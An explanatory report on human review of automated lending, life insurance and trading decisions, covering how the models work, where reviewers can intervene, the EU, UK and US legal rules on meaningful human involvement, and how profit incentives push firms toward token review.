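# Human review of automated credit, insurance and trading decisions made for profit

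## How are credit, insurance and trading decisions automated, and where can a person step in?

Lenders, insurers and trading firms use computer models to make decisions that staff once made case by case: whether to grant a loan, what to charge for life cover, when to buy a share. In human review, a person checks a model's recommendation and can change or stop it. European and British data protection law gives people a right to human review of some decisions, and market rules require trading firms to be able to halt their own systems. Firms build or buy these models to raise profit, while review takes staff time and sometimes loses them a profitable deal. Whether review can still change outcomes under that pressure depends partly on where in the process the reviewer steps in. The figures in the three examples that follow are invented.

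### A loan application

A woman applies to an online lender for an £8,000 loan over four years. She enters her income, rent, job and address. The lender's system adds her file from a credit reference agency, a company that collects records of how people have repaid past debts. The system then turns all this into perhaps a few hundred numbers, including the share of her card limit in use and the months since her last missed payment.

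A model converts that list into a score, which represents the estimated probability that she will default within, say, a year. Its developer trained it on past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows. Older scorecards add up points for each answer. Many newer models use gradient boosting, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. It made up 32% of all the uses of AI that firms reported, in credit and elsewhere.

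Suppose her estimated risk is 6%. The lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above its cut-off of 8%, so she passes. She must also meet fixed rules on fraud and affordability, which can lead to a refusal whatever her score. The system then looks up her interest rate, which might be 17%, compared with 8% for an applicant whose risk is 2%. An offer appears on her screen seconds after she applied.

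At 9%, the lender would have refused her. A US lender must then give her the main reasons or tell her how to get them. Lenders often identify these reasons by calculating how much each item in her file raised or lowered the score. One such method, Shapley values, measures an item's effect across all possible combinations of the other items. In the Bank of England survey, 64% of firms reported using it for some purpose.

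No step so far needs a person, but the lender may decide to send applications between 7% and 8% to a loan officer. This handover from the automated process to a person is called a referral.

### A life insurance application

A 45-year-old man applies for £300,000 of cover over twenty years. He fills in a questionnaire about smoking, height and weight, illnesses, medicines, his parents' health and his job. Some answers lead to further questions. If he reports high blood pressure, for example, he must also give his latest reading and its date. A rules engine, a program that holds the insurer's underwriting manual as if-then rules, then checks his answers against those rules. Some insurers add a statistical model of mortality, and American insurers may also use prescription and driving records.

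The result is a risk class, a group of people whom the insurer expects to die at similar rates and charges the same price for the same cover. A non-smoker with well-controlled blood pressure may be in the standard class, while the insurer may charge more for poorly controlled diabetes and postpone or refuse cover after a recent cancer. Straightforward applicants get cover at once. The rest are referred to an underwriter, who can ask for a doctor's report or a blood test. Referrals are routine because a questionnaire cannot establish how serious a condition such as a heart murmur is.

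Insurers can also score people on data that has little obvious connection with the risk. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, gives an example in its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026). A motor insurer's software analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe", and turns the class into a risk score that sets the premium. The ICO treats the premium as an automated decision about a person if no one is meaningfully involved in setting it, even though nobody is refused cover. Insurers also automate decisions about claims.

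### A trading order

A fund's model forecasts that a share will rise by 0.3% over the next hour. Traders call such a forecast a signal. Another program weighs the signal against the cost of trading and the risk in the fund's existing holdings, and calculates that the fund should buy 50,000 shares. A single order of that size would push up the price the fund pays, so an execution algorithm splits it into several hundred small orders and spreads them over the hour. Automated checks test each order's size, its price and the fund's total exposure. A failed check can trigger a soft block, which is a warning that a trader can dismiss, or a hard block, which stops the order. Orders that pass go to the exchange, where a computer matches them with sellers, and the fund's programs receive a report of each completed trade.

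A person could approve the decision to buy 50,000 shares, because an hour leaves time for that. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Its offers can go out of date in less than a thousandth of a second, so its software revises them constantly, too fast for a person to approve each change. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a change on a screen, and in that time a system that sends 1,000 orders a second has sent 200. Judging what the change means takes far longer.

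### What it means to optimise for profit

Each of these systems has an objective function, the quantity that a model or decision rule is built to maximise. In trading, it may be profit minus a penalty for risk. Credit and insurance systems usually pursue profit less directly. In credit, the developer trains a model to predict defaults accurately, and the lender then sets the approval cut-off and prices so that expected interest exceeds expected losses. Some lenders may instead train a model to predict the profit from each customer, which can rank a borrower who often pays late and incurs fees above one who repays early.

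A reviewer may disagree with a refusal for two reasons. The estimate may be wrong, for example because the credit file has mixed up two people with the same name. Or the estimate may be sound, but the reviewer may still think the refusal unjustified, because an 8% cut-off reflects the lender's margins as much as the applicant's character. Authority to correct the file does not allow the reviewer to change the cut-off.

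### Where a person can act

People set policy before any application arrives. They choose the data, the objective function, the cut-off, the conditions for a referral and the limits on a trading system. These choices probably affect more outcomes than any later decision. If the lender lowers its cut-off from 8% to 7%, it refuses everyone in between. But the people who set policy never see the woman with the £8,000 loan, and cannot know that her one missed payment was the bank's mistake.

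A firm can instead have a person decide every case, using the model's output as a recommendation. Large business loans often work this way. An override is a decision that differs from the model's recommendation, such as when a loan officer approves a loan after a recommendation to refuse it, or the reverse. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases that end in an override. The obstacle is the cost of staff, since a lender with 1,000 applications a day needs about 21 full-time reviewers if each case takes ten minutes. If each case takes thirty seconds, one person can review them all in a little over eight hours, and the lender can still report that a person decided every case.

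With referral, reviewers still take ten minutes per case but review fewer cases. The Bank of England used the term "semi-autonomous" for such systems, which make a range of decisions alone but involve people in "critical or ambiguous" ones. The weakness is that reviewers see only the cases that the rules mark as doubtful. If a corrupted file causes the model to score an applicant at 30%, the case never reaches a reviewer, because a score of 30% does not look doubtful.

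Reconsideration after a complaint can catch the mistake in that applicant's case, but only if she knows that something went wrong and complains. The ICO points out that profiling is often invisible to the people it affects. A refused borrower at least knows about the refusal, but a driver who pays £90 too much because of a social media post has no reason to suspect it. The decision has also taken effect by the time anyone complains, so the borrower may already have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

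Finally, a person can supervise a running system and stop it. On a trading desk, the supervisor watches positions, losses and the number of orders, and has a kill switch, which cancels the system's open orders and prevents new ones. In fast trading, this is the only way a person can intervene in real time. Orders move too quickly for a person to approve each one, and referring an order to a person would delay it until its price was no longer available. People set policy before trading begins, and complaints afterwards help little because exchanges cancel completed trades only in narrow cases of obvious error. Even the supervisor judges a stream of orders rather than any single one, and the kill switch does not reverse trades already made.

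For that reason, firms pair the supervisor with automatic limits. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the group, which the Bank of England and the FCA convene, named speed and autonomy among the sources of failure in advanced uses of AI. Some members thought predefined circuit breakers appropriate for the riskier uses.

Some firms would like to extend the supervisory model well beyond trading. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants at its meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 said that the rise of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, a local news report, describes a similar position at Hong Kong's securities regulator, which wants controls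 in proportion to a system's powers and possible impact and does not demand human approval of every output or action. There is a case for this approach where actions are numerous and individually small. But speed is a poor argument for it in lending or life insurance, because a loan application, unlike a quote on an exchange, can usually wait a few hours for a reviewer.

### When a person's part counts

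Putting a person at one of these points achieves little by itself. Here, meaningful human involvement means that a person considers the case, understands the system, and has the authority and time to change the outcome before it takes effect. Token review is a human sign-off with no real influence on the outcome, and it often happens when reviewers have only thirty seconds per case. Under data protection law, a decision made without meaningful human involvement is solely automated, even if an employee clicked "approve". Financial supervisors make the same distinction in less precise terms. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice include meaningful oversight as opposed to a "box-ticking exercise".

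It is easy to look for human involvement at the wrong step. If a lender's software refuses 40% of applicants outright and passes the others to loan officers, the officers' careful study of each file does not help the applicants already refused. The ICO warns that a firm that misidentifies which step is the decision will probably also misjudge whether a person was involved in it.

Understanding may be the hardest condition to meet. In 2024, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because so much of it came from outside suppliers, while 34% said they understood it completely. Two years later, only 24% said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on a *Financial Times* report. These answers describe whole firms, and an individual loan officer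 presumably knows less than the firm's modelling team.

### How common automation is

The 2024 survey was for two years the standard source on how automated British finance was. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% used AI, with insurers highest at 95%. Of all AI use cases, 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank of England counted fraud detection, cybersecurity and internal paperwork along with credit and insurance, so the 55% is not a share of loans or policies. Firms rated only 16% of the use cases as highly material to their business, though general insurance and retail banking were among the areas with the most of these.

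The two regulators published a successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a trade-press account, gives the main results. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI. The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire also answered questions about agents:

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
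|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

At most 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even with plans for the coming year included.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, which weakens the rise from 75% to 86% as evidence of growth. The two figures of 2% don't show that autonomy stayed the same, because the older one is a share of use cases and the newer one is a share of firms, or about two of the 105 that responded. Shares of firms also count large and small users equally, although the ten largest users accounted for 62% of all the high-materiality systems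 in the survey, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

The figures on agents are poor evidence about older kinds of automation. 凤凰网财经 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. These firms could still make heavy use of execution algorithms, which have split and timed orders for decades. Neither those algorithms nor a scorecard that refuses loans without a person's involvement is an agent.

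Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. The ICO adds that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. That inference holds only if their involvement is meaningful. Among businesses that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs and 67% say they check them significantly, but either answer could mean ten minutes a case or thirty seconds.

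## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

If an employee of a British lender spends thirty seconds on a file before a loan is refused, the borrower's rights depend on whether that counts as meaningful involvement in the decision. Much the same was true in the European Union until 20 November 2026, when a new directive gave borrowers a right to human review whenever automated processing plays any part in assessing them. United States federal law entitles borrowers to reasons for a refusal but not to human review, and none of these laws requires the lender to make the loan.

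### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right as a prohibition, which a firm can breach even if nobody complains.

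The prohibition has three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, express their point of view and contest the decision. National laws that authorise automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved before the decision is made.

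SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. It scores each person by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and predicting their behaviour from how that group behaved in the past. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

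The Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Article 22 requires a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that the scoring by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The score's effect depended on how lenders used it, and according to the Wiesbaden court, they refused a bank loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was insufficient.

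A bank employee's final say did not settle whether the decision was automated, because the decisive step was SCHUFA's calculation of the score, which came before the employee acted. The judges also had a practical reason for treating the score as a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as one, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

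The judgment gives no percentage to define "strongly". "Almost all cases" describes what the Wiesbaden court found about low scores, and a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers could argue either way. A high rate of agreement between officers and scores is also ambiguous evidence, because officers may refuse nearly everyone with a very low score either because they defer to the number or because they read the files and find that most of these applicants are poor risks.

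The SCHUFA judgment also concerned a score from an outside company. The argument about missing information is weaker when a lender runs its own model and its loan officer signs off on the result, because one firm holds both the score and the explanation. In that case a court would probably have to examine what the officer did, which the SCHUFA judges did not need to do.

The same court considered trade secrecy again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit check to refuse a customer a contract worth about €10 a month. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the scoring company had actually applied, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest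 in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The ruling matters for human review because a borrower who does not know which entry led to her refusal can hardly tell a reviewer what to check.

### What counts as involvement in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software refuse a loan.

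Two restrictions remain. The first bars a firm from using sensitive data, such as health records, to make a significant decision by machine alone. The firm may do so only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the firm can also rely on a contract or a legal rule. This restriction affects life insurers much more than lenders. The second concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a list of public-interest purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, and has little to do with ordinary lending.

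Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement in the statute, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A lender needs someone to have taken a meaningful part in the decision, but for the intelligence services an unused opportunity would be enough.

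The Act does not define "meaningful". Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to outlaw the thirty-second sign-off, or to approve it. The most detailed reading for now is the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. It lists five things that the person involved should do or have:

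- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every decision. A lender that spot-checks one refusal in fifty therefore still makes solely automated decisions about the other forty-nine. The reviewer must also act before the lender applies the decision, while someone can still change it. Designing the model does not count as human involvement, and neither does entering an applicant's details for the software to assess.

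Firms should also keep a record of how the person took part. The draft uses "must" for the timing and "should" for the five criteria and the record. In ICO guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks what the regulator expects a firm to do to comply, so a missing record is not automatically a breach. But data protection law requires firms to demonstrate their compliance, and a lender with no record of what its officers did would have little evidence to show an investigator.

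In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system analyses a customer's spending and repayments and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. Nobody reviews the decision unless the customer challenges it, so the ICO finds no meaningful human involvement. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this review as meaningful, but does not specify how long or how carefully the manager looked at the data.

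Time is the obvious omission from the five criteria. A lender could train its loan officers well, give them full authority and show them the complete file, but allow them only thirty seconds per case. They would struggle to take account of a few hundred data points in that time, so the fifth criterion should rule out the worst arrangements. The ICO also calls its list non-exhaustive. But the draft sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so a firm that wants the cheapest compliant review has an incentive to keep reviews short.

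The draft is also unclear about fixed rules. The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person set earlier, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A lender could not defend its 8% cut-off this way, because the software has to evaluate the applicant before it can apply the cut-off. A rule that refuses everyone who has been bankrupt in the past six years is harder to classify, because the software evaluates almost nothing but the applicant is still refused the loan.

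### Review after the decision

Under Article 22C, a British firm that makes solely automated significant decisions must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human intervention, which a person can request after the decision, from human involvement, which happens while the firm is deciding. In the draft, the ICO expects much the same of the reviewer in both cases, including authority to change the result.

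For a refused loan, the information might include the data the lender used, the period it covered, and the risk factors the system identified. The reviewer should see all the data the system used, along with any new evidence from the applicant. The firm must act on a request within one month, or up to three months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Spot checks are not enough here either, because the applicant must be able to start the review. The ICO adds that firms should track the results, since frequent reversals of challenged decisions may indicate a fault in the system.

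These duties give a lender a reason to claim human involvement. If a loan officer took a meaningful part in the refusal, Article 22C does not apply and the applicant has no right under it to have the decision reviewed. That is defensible when the officer studied the applicant's file. But a lender that passes off a token check as meaningful involvement also avoids the notices and reviews, and the applicant cannot tell from the refusal letter what the officer did.

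The ICO had not published the final guidance by mid-November 2026. Its consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer, but the list of planned guidance in the ICO's *Technology* gave "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous version remains available until the new text is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), but that version predates the change in the law.

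Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than guidance.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has placed a duty on EU lenders that applies whether or not a decision is "solely" automated. The directive covers loans of up to €100,000 with no lower limit, as Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains, and includes some interest-free and deferred-payment products that the 2008 directive left out. Directives take effect through national law, so an Irish borrower, for example, relies on Irish regulations that began to apply on the same day.

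The directive gives consumers a right to human intervention "whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing", according to the European Parliament's summary. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express a point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The lender must also tell consumers that they have this right.

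The directive's "involves" covers many more decisions than Article 22's "solely". Suppose a loan officer considers every file for ten minutes with a credit score on the screen. Her involvement is meaningful, so the lender's decision probably falls outside Article 22. But the assessment still involves automated processing, so a refused applicant can demand a review under the directive. The applicant does not have to prove that the officer's work was a formality, which would be almost impossible from outside the bank. Most consumer lenders use a score or an automated affordability check, so most refused applicants should have this right.

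The directive is weaker in other respects. It does not prohibit automated refusals, and the consumer has to ask for the review. Its list of rights includes nothing like the ICO's five criteria, so the reviewer may have little training or discretion. The lender carries out the review itself, and the directive does not require a different employee from the one who refused the loan.

Mistakes in the borrower's favour are harder for a lender to correct. Once the parties have signed, the lender may not cancel the agreement or change it to the borrower's detriment on the ground that it assessed her creditworthiness wrongly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. This rule is in the paragraph before the one on human intervention, as reproduced by Lawplayer, a legal database. A lender that wants a person to catch mistaken approvals must therefore have that person review them before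 the agreement is signed.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses review through duties on the firms that build and use AI systems. It classes systems as high-risk if they assess an individual's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category, and the high-risk list does not include motor insurance or trading.

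Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other information shows it is wrong. A separate article requires the lender or insurer using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also requires the system to keep logs.

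Article 14 of the AI Act does not entitle an applicant to a review of her own case. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and a lender might meet that requirement with supervisors who monitor decisions as they are made and examine a sample. Most refusals under that arrangement would still count as solely automated under the ICO's draft. A lender could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still owe every refused applicant a review under data protection law.

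The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them for credit and insurance to 2 December 2027. Until then, borrowers must rely mainly on Article 22 and the Consumer Credit Directive. Of the three, a person refused life or health insurance can rely only on Article 22, because the directive covers only credit.

### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

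Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state its main reasons specifically or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. It may not simply reply that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

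Under the official commentary on Regulation B, when a scoring system causes a refusal, the lender's reasons must come from factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose the true reason even if the applicant cannot see how that factor relates to repaying a loan. If a lender combines a score with an officer's judgement, the reasons must come from whichever of the two the applicant failed. Regulation B therefore distinguishes people from models only so that the explanation is accurate. Applicants receive the same kind of notice whether software or a careful officer refused them, and they cannot require anyone to reconsider in either case.

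She can still reach a person indirectly through the reason given in the notice. If it cites late payments but she paid on time, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her dispute the entry with the credit reference agency. The agency must normally investigate within 30 days. The dispute can correct her file, but it does not reopen the lender's decision, so she would have to apply again.

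Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. As enacted, it covered lending and insurance, among other fields, and gave consumers who received an adverse decision the right to learn the reasons, correct wrong data, and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law applied wherever an AI system was a "substantial factor" in the decision, so, as with the Consumer Credit Directive, an employee's sign-off would not have removed these rights. It also treated banks as compliant if their supervisors already applied equivalent rules on AI. In 2025 the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and pressure to rewrite the law continued, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a Colorado lender's current duties.

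California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending, among other fields, and apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is similar to the ICO's. Consumers can opt out of such decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn them.

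California's rule names lending, but it will probably apply to few ordinary loan applications. The state's privacy statute exempts personal information that the federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank collects when someone applies for a loan.

### What regulators have punished

The German fines in consumer finance have so far concerned failures to explain automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a man with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank sent him general remarks about scoring. The authority did not name the bank, but press reports identified it as Deutsche Kreditbank. The authority considered that the man could not properly contest the refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

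The Hamburg authority fined a financial firm €492,000 in 2025 in a similar case. The firm's system had refused credit card applications from customers with good credit, and the firm did not adequately answer those who asked why. Neither regulator fined a firm because a reviewer had approved the system's decisions without properly checking them.

Drivers sued Uber, the ride-hailing company, after it deactivated their accounts because its systems had flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had examined the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in these decisions was little more than symbolic, so it treated them as automated.

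A duty to explain a decision is probably easier to enforce than a duty to have a person review it. A regulator can read a refusal letter and see whether it contains reasons. To show that a review was a formality, the regulator has to find out what the employee looked at and whether she could have decided differently, and the firm holds nearly all of that evidence.

### One refused loan under three sets of rules

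Suppose the model instead puts the £8,000 loan applicant's risk at 9%, above the lender's 8% cut-off, partly because of a missed payment that was her bank's mistake. Her right to have a person review the refusal depends on where she lives and, in Britain, on what the lender's staff did before the refusal.

| | Software refuses her alone | An officer signs the refusal without considering her file | An officer considers her file and refuses |
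|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Review under Article 22 and the Consumer Credit Directive | The same | Review under the Consumer Credit Directive |
| UK | Review under Article 22C | The same, if the token sign-off comes to light | No review under Article 22C |
| US federal law | Reasons, but no review | Reasons, but no review | Reasons, but no review |

In Dublin, the lender can refuse her by machine only if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and it would probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract. She can ask for an explanation, point out the mistake, and have an employee review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender had relied heavily on an outside agency's score, she could turn to the agency too.

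In Manchester, the lender needs no exception. It must tell her about the automated decision and how to challenge it, and ordinarily must respond to a challenge within a month. If the lender says an officer was meaningfully involved, she may first have to persuade the ICO or a court that the officer was not. She can still use her general data protection rights to have the false entry corrected, but the lender does not then have to reconsider its decision.

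A loan applicant in Chicago learns within 30 days that the lender refused her because of a late payment, or that she can ask for the reason. She disputes the entry with the credit reporting agency, waits for the correction and applies again. She may get the right decision without any employee of the lender looking at her case.

If the file records the missed payment by mistake, correcting it might bring her estimated risk down to 6%. But if she did miss the payment because she was in hospital, the file is accurate and her estimated risk stays at 9%. A European or British reviewer can hear her explanation, but it helps her only if the lender lets its reviewers approve someone above the cut-off. The ICO's draft calls for "discretion and authority to alter the decision", and an officer who may correct data but must then follow the score appears to have neither.

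## How does the pursuit of profit affect human review?

A lender sets its approval cut-off by weighing what it earns on a repaid loan against what it loses on a default. It uses a similar calculation to decide which refusals are worth paying a person to check. Loan figures below are invented unless a source is named.

### How a lender sets its cut-off

Suppose a loan earns the lender a margin *m* if the borrower repays and costs it *L* if she defaults, which happens with probability *p*. Lending pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

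(1 − p)m > pL

A lender can expect to profit from a loan only if the probability of default, p, is below m/(m + L), where m is the margin on a repaid loan and L is the loss on a default. With a margin of £300 and a loss of £2,700, the cut-off is 300/3,000, or 10%. One default cancels the margin on nine repaid loans, so the lender needs more than nine borrowers in ten to repay to make a profit.

The applicant's own circumstances don't appear in the formula. If the lender charges more interest, *m* rises, and if it gets better at recovering bad debts, *L* falls. Either change raises the cut-off, so the lender can accept riskier people. Real lenders also consider repeat business and the chance that a higher rate will cause defaults, but the basic trade-off is the same.

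### When a review pays for itself

At a predicted risk of 12%, the lender expects to lose £60 on the loan, so the model refuses it. But 12% is an average over applicants the model scores the same. Suppose half of them are 4% risks and half are 20% risks, and a reviewer can tell them apart by checking payslips and telephoning them. A loan to a 4% risk is worth £180 to the lender, while a loan to a 20% risk loses £300. The reviewer approves only the 4% risks, so review earns an average of £90 per case. If each review costs £25, the lender is £65 better off per case.

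Among applicants with a predicted risk of 18.4%, only one in ten might have an actual risk of 4%, with the rest at 20%. Review then earns £18 per case but still costs £25, so a lender that cares only about profit will let these refusals stand.

That sum leaves out the applicant's losses. Suppose each wrongly refused applicant (a 4% risk whom the lender turns away) loses £200 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. Finding her is then worth £380 to her and the lender together, so review is worth £38 per case. That is more than review costs, but the lender receives only £18 of the £38.

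The lender's interest and the wider interest still agree over most of the range of predicted risk. If only the mix of 4% and 20% risks changes, reviewing refusals pays the lender up to a predicted risk of about 17.8%, and pays the lender and applicants together up to about 18.9%. The two interests conflict between these figures, well above the cut-off, and this range would be wider if reviews cost more. Reviewing approvals also pays from a predicted risk of about 5.3% up to the cut-off, because it catches 20% risks whom the model would have approved. Review is worth most at the cut-off itself, so a lender has a commercial reason to refer borderline cases to a person even if no law requires it.

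### The refused applicants who would have repaid

A real lender does not know whether half of a group or only a tenth of it has a 4% risk of default. It finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records never show when it mistakenly refused someone who would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

A lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender, which include 390,644 applications from 2012 that ended either in a refusal or in a loan with a known outcome. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of the loans defaulted. LendingClub refused the other 337,277 applications (86%), so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

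A model that looks accurate on accepted borrowers may be much less accurate on all applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models. Lenders often use "reject inference" to estimate the missing outcomes for rejected applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that this method reweights or extrapolates from the known outcomes. The estimates can be wrong if past loan officers refused people for reasons that the data does not record.

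Selective labels also hide the value of review. A lender that has never lent to anyone at a predicted 12% cannot know that careful review of that group would earn it £90 a case. It could find out by lending to everyone in the group, but a test with 500 applicants would cost £30,000 at an average loss of £60 each. Few lenders seem willing to pay for this, but the online platform in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) approved every application for three weeks so that researchers could see who repaid.

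*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a narrower test at a South African lender. Loan officers sorted refused applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer chose some of the marginal ones at random and instructed the officers to approve them. The sample contained 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Six to twelve months later, those chosen for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, though they reported more stress and depression. The extra loans appear to have been profitable, but much less so than the lender's usual ones.

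The £200 loss in the example is therefore plausible, and some refusals cost the lender money too. The result may not apply to ordinary British or American loans, because the loans studied lasted four months at an annual rate of 200%, and the median loan was $127.

### Caseload, speed and blame

The officers in South Africa approved only 53% of the applicants the computer had marked for approval, although management had instructed them to follow it every time. Karlan and Zinman point out that the officers' pay rewarded them for avoiding risk. A reviewer responds to what her employer measures, even when the employer wants something else.

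Caseload is the simplest pressure on human review. Suppose a careful review costs £25, while a rushed one costs £5 but finds only a third of the 4% risks. At a predicted risk of 12%, the lender makes £65 per case from careful review and £25 from rushed review, so careful review is more profitable. At 18.4%, the lender loses £7 per case on careful review but makes £1 on rushed review. A lender that must review every refusal therefore gains by rushing the clearer ones. Insurers that want doctors to check claims face a similar choice.

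Speed targets also discourage overrides, because agreeing with the model is usually quicker. Agreement may take only one click, while an override may require a written reason and a second signature. If an officer has ten minutes per case and each override takes an extra five, ten overrides a day put her five cases behind a colleague who makes none, a gap she can close by overriding less.

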